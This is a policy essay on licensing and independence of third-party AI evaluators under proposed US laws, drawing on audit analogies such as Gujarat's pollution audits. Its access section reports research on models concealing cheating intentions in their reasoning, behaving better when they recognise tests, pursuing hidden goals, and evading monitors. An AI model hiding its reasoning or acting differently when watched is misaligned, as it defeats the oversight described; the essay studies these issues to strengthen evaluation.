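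An applicant hoping to assess Tern might propose that experienced virologists spend 80 hours seeking dangerous help from the model. The applicant would also explain what it would tell Tern to do about a filter that let dangerous answers through, and how it would replace the exercise once the exercise became too easy.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" that the models it assessed achieved acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. If officials read the second requirement strictly, no plan can meet it, because an evaluator can recommend a fix but only the developer can make it. They would then license nobody, and the largest developers would never have to hire an IVO. Congress could avoid this by requiring instead that the plan be likely to reveal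 inadequate precautions.

Expert panels, each covering one or more catastrophic risks, would advise on granting and revoking licences. The panels are sensible because an official who understands hacking may know nothing about pathogens. But the field is small, and many of the best-informed candidates will work for an applicant, one of its rivals or a developer. The bill leaves the panels' membership to regulations, which should at least exclude anyone with an interest in the application under review.

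An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment. For example, an accounting firm might examine Tern's management itself and hire biosecurity specialists to test the model. The specialists would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The accounting firm would remain responsible for the whole report, even for the parts it subcontracted, and one of its officers would have to certify that the firm was qualified to do the work. It would therefore need someone in-house who could recognise a poor virology test.

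The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had submitted a misleading plan, departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence, broken its duties under the Act or used obsolete methods. With one exception, the Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified were found to be inadequately safeguarded. SB 813 does not list a similar ground, so California's agency does not have to consider how the models turned out.

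### Does the revocation rule reward candour?

Under the exception, an IVO keeps its licence if it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and the fault persisted because the developer did not apply that remedy. If the Under Secretary found Tern's safeguards inadequate, the bill, read literally, would produce these results.

| What the IVO did | What happened at Tern | Licence |
|---|---|---|
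| Reported the leaky filter and recommended an adequate repair | Tern ignored the advice | Kept |
| Reported the filter and recommended a repair that seemed sound | Tern made the repair, but it did not work | Lost |
| Tested carefully but missed the fault | An attacker invented a new technique | Lost |
| Missed the fault | Tern had hidden the relevant records | Lost |
| Warned of 60 possible faults, with an adequate remedy for each | Tern fixed ten, and one of the others proved serious | Kept |

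The exception does give an IVO a strong reason to put the weaknesses it knows about in writing, however much Tern objects. Without the exception, an IVO could lose its licence because a developer was stubborn, and careful evaluators might refuse the riskiest clients.

But the rule also encourages excess caution, because a missed fault can end an IVO's business while a false alarm carries no penalty under the licence. Even if an IVO thinks a weakness has only a one in fifty chance of mattering, its safest course is to report it and recommend an expensive remedy. Its reports could end up like the leaflets in medicine packets, which list so many side effects that patients cannot tell which ones to worry about. Tern might then overlook the one warning that mattered, and the IVO would still be safe because its report had included it.

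Commercial pressure works in the other direction, since Tern chooses its IVO and could replace one that raised 60 alarms. An IVO would therefore have to weigh the risk of losing a client against the risk that the Under Secretary would discover a lenient report. Catastrophes are too rare to expose many bad assessments, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order further assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If the Under Secretary ordered these checks on a random fifth of all reports, an IVO that wrote four reports a year would have a 59 per cent chance of being checked at least once in that year. If the Under Secretary never ordered any, a lenient IVO would be unlikely to be caught.

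Lawsuits would add almost no pressure on IVOs to be careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a good reason for the immunity, since few small evaluators could buy insurance against a disaster that killed thousands. But it also means that the main pressure would come from the threat of losing the licence.

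The threat of revocation may be less credible than it looks. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors indicted it over Enron. That left big companies with four auditors to choose from, and many people think officials have since been reluctant to risk losing another. If only three IVOs had licences, revoking one licence would remove a third of them, so an Under Secretary might avoid making a finding that would require revocation.

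Congress could fix most of these problems by adopting a test of whether a competent evaluator with the same access would have found the fault. That test would protect an IVO that Tern had deceived but not one that had been careless. Congress could also require IVOs to rank their warnings by severity and state their confidence in each, so that officials could notice an IVO whose most severe warnings repeatedly failed to come true. For lesser failures, the Under Secretary could put an IVO on probation or stop it from taking new clients.

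### Licensing before anyone agrees on methods

Licensing evaluators creates a circular problem. Officials need agreed methods to judge evaluators, but those methods come largely from experience that evaluators could not gain without a license. Federal guidance will not solve this soon, because NIST was still collecting comments on its draft evaluation framework in October.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's AB 1405 in 2025 because AI auditing was "nascent", and preferred impact assessments, which companies usually carry out themselves. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, agreed that the field was new but concluded that it needed structure and standards to grow, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. TechEquity Action's argument is stronger, because evaluators will not gain experience while developers assess themselves.

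The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 partly solve the problem by letting applicants propose their own methods. An official could compare several proposed tests for dangerous virology advice instead of inventing one, consult experts, license the good applicants and expect later ones to match the best. Methods could then improve without a new statute. But an official who does not know what a good test looks like will also struggle to recognise one in an application.

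Provisional licences would help officials judge which evaluators are qualified. Officials could give an evaluator a one-year licence to assess a single risk, such as hacking, and grant a full licence only after examining its finished work. Voluntary schemes could provide similar evidence of competence. Connecticut authorised a pilot in May 2026 in which the state sets safety goals and independent experts check whether products meet them, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026). Success in a voluntary pilot would be only a first step, because the products may be much easier to assess than a frontier model.

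#### The most lenient evaluator

Letting applicants write their own tests also leaves room for lenient tests. Suppose one licensed IVO has specialists attack Tern's filter for 80 hours, while another sends it 300 standard requests, charges a tenth as much and finds fewer faults. If Tern chooses the cheaper one, the first IVO may have to cut its testing hours to stay in business. Official recognition does not prevent this. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the government recognised all the main credit-rating agencies, but banks selling mortgage securities could still choose whichever was most generous.

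In 2025 Fathom, which later sponsored SB 813, argued that market forces would direct attention to the greatest risks. By June 2026 it was more cautious, saying that a competitive market fits voluntary certification "more naturally" than mandatory checks for catastrophic risk, and it left open whether there should be one IVO or several. The distinction makes sense, because a company that seeks a voluntary certificate wants customers to trust the certificate and so has some reason to choose a respected certifier. A company legally required to obtain a report may want only the least troublesome one.

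Developers disagree about how much choice they should have over their evaluators. Fathom reports that OpenAI's plan would let developers hire their own auditors without a government licensing scheme, while Anthropic's framework includes safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Anthropic also wants the government to explore licensing and support new evaluators, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813.

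A common minimum standard for assessments would limit the damage from competition among IVOs. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements, and one could be that specialists attack every safeguard for a set number of hours. IVOs could still compete by finding more faults than the minimum would reveal. A single IVO would prevent developers from shopping among evaluators, but its blind spots would affect every developer, and there would be no second assessment to compare with its own. Two or three IVOs that occasionally repeated one another's work would be better, if the country can supply them.

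### Who could do the work?

Few organisations could alone carry out a full assessment, which would have to cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, loss of control, and how the AI company is run. METR and Apollo Research have studied how models deceive and evade oversight, but both are small. Irregular builds hacking tests, which would cover only one part of the work. Scale is much larger, but would find it hard to show that it is independent of the AI industry because Meta owns a stake in it. The four biggest accounting firms each employ hundreds of thousands of people who know how to examine a company's controls, but very few of them could test a model's advice on growing a virus.

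The likely solution is a consortium, which the subcontracting rule allows. Rival IVOs might then hire the same few virologists. The Under Secretary could ask a second IVO to check the first, but if both used the same virologists, those virologists might repeat their mistake. Applicants would have to name their subcontractors in their plans, so the Under Secretary could see any overlap and choose a second IVO with different subcontractors.

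IVOs would also have few customers, because only developers in the bill's top tier would need one, and that tier probably includes fewer than ten companies. If eight developers divided their business equally among four IVOs, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from licensed work. A newcomer might reasonably decide that applying was not worth the effort.

Voting machine testing in the US is a useful comparison. NVLAP assesses the laboratories, and a federal commission decides whether to accredit them. A few manufacturers supply most of the machines, and in recent years only two laboratories have been accredited to test them. Two may be enough for machines that change slowly and have detailed federal guidelines, but it may be too few for frontier AI, where developers release new models every few months.

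Independent assessments may not require many specialists. If each one kept 15 specialists busy all year, assessing eight developers would take 120. But developers want to hire many of the same people and can usually pay them more. State requirements would add to the demand, especially if Massachusetts passed its plan for assessments every 120 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to entry. Its first report could arrive up to a year after enactment, which would be late to start training specialists such as virologists.

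Congress could instead phase in private evaluation. IVOs could begin with hacking and company management, where private expertise is most plentiful, while CAISI and the national laboratories assessed biological, chemical and nuclear risks. IVOs could take over parts of that work as they gained staff and any necessary security clearances. CAISI would need a much larger budget in the meantime, but the government could test for the most dangerous capabilities without waiting for a private market to develop.

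## Can an evaluator stay independent of the company that pays it?

A licensed evaluator with excellent virologists can still go easy on a client. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from each of its two clients, and it finds that one of them, Tern Labs, has a filter that is easy to beat. Tern pays the same fee whatever the IVO reports, so the contract satisfies any ban on result-dependent fees. But even if nobody at Tern makes a threat, the IVO could lose half its income if it writes a critical report and Tern hires another evaluator the next year.

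CDT similarly warned that AI companies may be reluctant to hire rigorous auditors when others offer more superficial audits. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, a 2024 publication by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, quotes CDT's comment.

Tern has other kinds of influence. It might buy a second service from the IVO, such as help building the filter, and the IVO would then be judging its own work. It might hire the IVO's staff. It also controls who sees its next model, which matters even to an evaluator that charges nothing. METR, for example, worried about future invitations after the Hugging Face break-in.

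An evaluator that refuses developers' money has to find donors, who may have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to one network of staff and funders with close ties to the industry. One of his examples is Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties do not show that any report was lenient, and a former insider may know best where to look, but readers need to know about the ties to take them into account.

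The Forum has a written standard on independence, AEF-1. In his sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman writes that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who, halfway through assessing a company, is offered a job there at four times his salary. The offer isn't explicitly conditional on the findings, but the evaluator can guess what would put it at risk.

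### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that different rules can make evaluators more honest comes from pollution audits of factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could decertify auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that could cost about $800 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

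Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
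2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

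Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat visits to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what the colleges found.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the repeat visits put there | 19% | 14% |
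| Readings, for all pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the soot and dust readings broke the limit, but the repeat visits found that 59 per cent did. The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 in the second year), and the same firm reported more pollution when the plant was not paying it. So the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors. A regulator that checked only credentials would have approved the same firms and received the false reports.

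About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also emitting less pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

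The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues explain why each change might have failed alone. An auditor who gets higher pay without any checks can take the money without doing better work, and repeat visits are a weak deterrent if plants can still reward a reputation for leniency. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. The researchers tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

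The trial lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people checking them. Gujarat's government was still convinced enough to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed price, and software picks the auditor so that officials cannot steer a plant towards a friendly auditor.

### From 473 factories to five developers

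The market for assessing frontier AI might have five large clients and three IVOs. A lottery would still stop Tern from punishing a critical IVO by hiring another. But the IVO would probably be assigned to Tern again within a few years, and Tern could hire away its best people in the meantime. Large developers would also put more pressure on whoever ran the lottery. Gujarat's industry sued to end the audit requirement and lost, but five of the world's richest companies could afford a longer fight.

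Repeat checks are harder to transfer. Two teams that measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, but two honest IVOs could disagree about whether Tern's precautions are adequate. If pay depended on matching a second opinion, IVOs might learn to give the conventional answer. Repeat checks suit compliance audits better, because questions such as whether an executive signed before a release have one right answer.

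Officials could check adequacy assessments by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. The government could have Tern weaken the filter on a test copy of its model, and if the IVO missed the weakness, officials would know it had made an error. Tern might tip the IVO off, so this could only supplement repeat assessments.

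The Gujarat auditors spent about a day at a plant on each visit, but an IVO might need months to understand a developer's systems. The economists suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need months to learn a client's business. Three years would be sensible for AI, provided the developer could not end the assignment early.

### Rating agencies and Enron

Before 2008 the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the credit ratings on them. The commission that investigated the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and a national fall in house prices explain some of the downgrades, so the figure alone does not prove that fees corrupted the ratings.

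A study cited by Duflo and colleagues provides better evidence. It compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Credit ratings are the closest parallel to an adequacy assessment. Both are judgments about a rare failure, and in both markets a few clients bring much of the work. The incentives may be worse in AI, because rating agencies' mistakes showed up within two or three years, whereas a careless independent verification organization (IVO) could go decades without a catastrophe exposing it.

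The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would make it harder for AI developers to shop for favorable reports the way banks shopped for generous ratings. Banks could do this partly because they paid only the rating agency they picked. New York's attorney general tried to stop the practice in 2008 with an agreement on upfront payment. Under the bill, an IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so Tern could not hide a finished report and commission a more favorable one.

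In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned rating agencies to new structured-finance securities. The final law required only a study instead, and regulators never created the board. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor, so a mandatory assignment scheme for AI would have few American precedents.

The Enron scandal involved a different kind of dependence, because the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it other services. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for the other services, and it could have lost both by auditing honestly. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required audit firms to replace the partner in charge every five years, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee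 of directors who were not company managers. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress declined to require it.

The ban on other services would be the easiest to carry over. The few people able to attack an AI filter are often the people developers ask to help build it, so a ban on doing both, even for different developers, would shrink an already small profession. A ban that applied client by client would exclude fewer people, since a firm that had built Tern's test environments could still assess the other four large developers.

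Commenters quoted in NTIA's *Financial Assurance* suggested AI boards modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects company auditors' work. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for most of the PCAOB, so it does not depend on money from the firms it inspects. But the Securities and Exchange Commission has power over its funding, so the levy does not protect it from politicians. According to CFO Dive, the commission cut the 2026 levy by 18.4 per cent, to $306 million, and the pay of the board's chair by 52 per cent.

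### What the bills contain

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the safeguards that disturb the market least.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | The evaluator and developer owning part of each other | FRONTIER Act, for compliance audits; Illinois; New York's A. 11636, until 2029; California's AB 1405, in its 2025 version |
| Ban on result-dependent fees | Payment for a good report | FRONTIER Act, for compliance audits; Illinois; A. 11636 |
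| Funding disclosure | Hidden dependence on clients or donors | FRONTIER Act, for IVOs |
| Cooling-off period | Job offers as a reward | AB 1405, 12 months in its 2025 version; A. 11636, if the state office chooses |
| Rotation of firms | Long, comfortable relationships | Absent from the FRONTIER Act and A. 11636 |
| Assignment by a public body | The developer choosing and replacing its evaluator | Absent from the FRONTIER Act and A. 11636 |
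| Pooled fees | Dependence on one client's payments | Absent from the FRONTIER Act and A. 11636 |
| Government review of the market | Problems that nobody foresaw | FRONTIER Act, in a yearly report to Congress |

The FRONTIER Act expressly bans financial interests and result-dependent fees for the compliance audit, where the auditor has less discretion. For the adequacy assessment, where a lenient IVO could do more damage, the House text leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Those rules must cover IVOs' funding sources and revenue, and checks on their staff and leaders. They could also include both bans and require IVOs to disclose their donors' AI shareholdings. Because a later Under Secretary could weaken the rules, Congress should write the two bans into the statute for adequacy assessments as well.

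New York's A. 11636 has a similar gap. Its ban on financial stakes covers only the years before 2029. After that, the state would rely on its accreditation rules, which need only consider whether a verifier can "address" conflicts of interest.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 had the firmest rule on jobs, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An auditor could not take a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Such a rule makes the promised job less certain, but someone offered four times their salary may be happy to wait a year. It also makes evaluation a less attractive career, since developers are the main alternative employers. It would also help to require auditors to report job talks and step aside at once, as US federal officials must when they negotiate with a company their work affects.

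Rotating evaluators does little if developers still choose them. Gujarat limited an audit firm to three years at a plant, but false reports were routine because the next plant also wanted a lenient auditor. With three IVOs and five developers, rotation would just pass the same clients around.

In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to use several evaluators and let them report their disagreements. A lenient evaluator would then risk embarrassment. The Forum would also give evaluators full editorial control and bar them from doing other significant business with frontier AI companies. These are good terms, but a developer can still choose several evaluators it expects to be lenient.

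The Government Accountability Office's yearly report under the FRONTIER Act would also cover how independent IVOs are, what threatens that independence and what Congress should change. This would mainly be useful for prompting later reform.

### A clearinghouse to assign evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal body, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, that would choose each developer's auditor. It would also accredit and oversee auditors and collect fees from the industry, using some of the money to help new auditing firms enter the market. Tern would pay the clearinghouse, so its auditor would lose nothing by criticising Tern. This is close to what worked in Gujarat, but the proposal would need to add repeat checks and an adequate fixed fee to match it fully.

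The plan's main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. A developer that wants to hide problems could decline to join and keep hiring its own evaluator. The plants in Gujarat could not choose which rules applied to them. Congress could solve this by requiring the largest developers to participate.

The direct cost would be modest. If each assessment needs 15 specialists, at a full cost of $500,000 each per year, and $2.5 million of computing and security, the cost would be $10 million per developer, or $50 million for five. Repeating a fifth of the work would add $10 million, and running the clearinghouse perhaps $5 million. The total of $65 million is more than six times CAISI's budget but about a fifth of the PCAOB's levy. Five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would together spend at least $16 billion a year on AI, so the fees would be less than 0.5 per cent of that.

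Other drawbacks are harder to measure in dollars. Each new auditor would take months to learn a developer's systems, and more people would see the developer's secrets. The clearinghouse might also send Tern an auditor that knew a lot about hacking but little about biology, so the lottery should include only firms qualified for the risk being evaluated. If a single body misjudged which auditors were competent, the mistake would harm every developer.

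Political pressure may be a bigger problem. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to secure the agencies a role in overseeing private auditors. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same pressure. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) describes similar doubts about the government's existing testing centre. Officials could assign a favoured developer the most lenient auditor. A public lottery run by software, as in Gujarat, would make that harder.

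A non-profit could run the scheme instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund under an independent organisation that takes advice from industry and civil society. It argues that this would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The White House would have less influence over a non-profit, but contributors would have more, because they could threaten to stop paying. A law that fixed their contributions would remove that threat.

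The government could also do more of the evaluating itself, so that companies would not pay their evaluators. Stein (2024) compared nine auditing regimes and found that the best division between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry and the kind of audit. For frontier AI, public testers make the most sense where classified knowledge already gives them an advantage.

### Should evaluators be immune from lawsuits?

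Accountants who miss a fraud can face ruinous lawsuits, which gives them a reason to resist a client. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of that threat for licensed IVOs.

Wilful misconduct would remain the only ground for suing an IVO over a catastrophe, and the bill takes its definition from the law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that had followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Victims could not demand the IVO's internal documents until it had been able to ask the court to dismiss the case, so they would need good evidence of bad intent before they could see the documents most likely to provide it.

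If Tern's IVO carelessly overlooked the leaky filter and an epidemic followed, the families of the dead could not sue the IVO. Now suppose the IVO knowingly writes a false report, and an AI cyberattack destroys $2 billion of equipment without hurting anyone. The owners could not sue either, because the exception covers only death and serious injury. The government could take away the IVO's licence, but that would not compensate anyone.

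The argument for immunity is that unlimited liability could drive away the evaluators best able to pay. An IVO with two clients and $20 million in yearly income would need 50 years of income to cover a $1 billion loss. A large accounting firm with billions to lose might refuse the work, while a small company with few assets might accept it because bankruptcy would limit its losses.

That argument supports a limit on damages better than it supports near-total immunity. NTIA suggested in 2024 that good outside evaluation may depend on auditors facing liability. Congress could let victims sue a careless IVO for up to three times its fee, or $30 million in Tern's case. An insurer might cover that amount, and would then have reason to ask how the IVO tests filters. Germany already caps what company auditors owe for ordinary negligence. An IVO that lied should lose the cap, whether the harm was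 to people or to property.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would rely on insurance more directly. Instead of letting developers pick their own auditors, it would require them to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer would risk its own capital on its assessment. An insurer that was too lenient with Tern could lose a lot of money, whereas an IVO with legal immunity would lose nothing in court. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so with a $1 billion policy it would have little financial reason to distinguish a model that might cause $1 billion of damage from one that might cause $100 billion.

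The immunity covers licensed IVOs but not the compliance auditors that the bill requires for a larger group of developers. A firm that only checked whether Tern had kept its promises would therefore face more legal risk than one that judged whether the model was safe. It is less clear whether subcontractors are covered, because the bill expressly gives them an IVO's obligations but does not mention its immunity. A small biosecurity laboratory might reasonably refuse to attack Tern's filter until Congress settled the question.

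## What must evaluators be allowed to see?

An evaluator that is independent of the fictional Tern Labs can still misjudge it if Tern shows only part of the evidence. Outside testers have often had little more access than a customer, who sends requests and reads the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case against relying on this "black-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They contrast it with white-box access, which lets an evaluator inspect and alter the model's inner workings, and with "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

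Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of possible requests, so they can find failures but can't explain them or show that none remain. With white-box access, software can calculate which changes to a request make a forbidden answer more likely, which is much faster than guessing. Evaluators can also retrain the model briefly to find out whether it has knowledge that doesn't normally appear in its answers.

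The table divides access into six kinds and gives examples of what each could and could not establish about Tern.

| What the evaluator gets | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Outsiders can get dangerous help past the filter | The model would be harmless without the filter |
| A version without safeguards | The model knows how to rescue a failed virus culture | A customer could get that advice from the chatbot |
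| Reasoning traces and logs | The model planned to cheat on a particular test | The model had no motive that it left unwritten |
| Weights and internal activations | Brief retraining brings out knowledge the model seemed to lack | Tern's staff would notice misuse |
| Training information | The virology test's questions were in the training data | The model will behave well in new situations |
| Staff and internal documents | An executive overruled a warning | There are no faults that Tern itself has missed |

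Developers have tended to grant access roughly in this order, but an evaluator can get a later kind without an earlier one. Some of METR's reviews relied on internal documents and involved no new testing.

### From the chatbot to the company's files

METR had little beyond interface access for its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. These results were good evidence of what the model could do, but METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because Anthropic had shared a small amount of other evidence.

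Testing a version without safeguards helps testers tell whether a model refused a dangerous request or was unable to help with it. Outsiders got dangerous help from Tern's chatbot with 31 of their 100 requests. Suppose they send the same requests to a version that never refuses, and it gives dangerous help with 35, including the original 31. The safeguards then stopped only four dangerous answers, not the 69 that the first test seemed to show, because the model couldn't give dangerous help with the other 65 requests. Tern's next model might be more capable, and the same filter would then let through much more dangerous help.

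Many reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for a pilot study that became the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

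Such reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat, but reasoning that shows no such plan is weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Training can make this worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that a model penalised for writing down its intention to cheat could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. An evaluator who reads Tern's traces therefore also needs some information about its training to know how far to trust them.

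The sheer number of logs makes them hard to review. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems, it first scanned them for signs of internet use, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. An outsider who saw only the flagged transcripts could not tell what the scan had missed, but with the full set they could run a different search. Somebody would still have to check that the set is complete, since Anthropic's earlier search had overlooked a whole group of transcripts. One way to check is to compare the logs with records of computer use. If a thousand chips ran for a week and left no transcripts, the developer should explain why.

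In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. Four teams are a small sample, and the experiment can't show how much the weights alone helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

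Activations may also help evaluators when a model recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some trials. An evaluator at Tern could use this method to estimate how much of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, though nobody can yet be sure of finding every such pattern.

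Evaluators can learn things from company documents and staff that they would not learn from testing the model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed a report that relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from automated research was very low.

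Evaluators who see only a company's documents can't learn about problems that nobody at the company has noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later report, mentions a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap. During that time, an evaluator could have read every memo on the subject and still believed the classifier was working.

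### METR's October review

Confidential documents changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The three METR reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

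The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of limits on what the models could do. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends). METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. This is much less comforting than simple agreement, because the next model may not have the same limits and the safeguards would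 still be weak.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report could therefore have formed too favourable a view. Withholding such examples can be justified, since describing what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it. But it makes confidential outside review more important, because nobody else outside the company could correct that view.

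Even so, METR saw only the examples that Anthropic had chosen to write up. It did not search the logs behind them, so it could not say whether the examples were typical or whether there were worse ones. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but it did not use that right or redact anything, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's check.

METR had agreed to this review before Anthropic widened its access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, on company hardware and premises, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

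The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. They had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. The October review covered a different danger, so comparing the two can't show how much the extra access contributed.

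Evaluators with more access still had to use judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### How much assurance does access buy?

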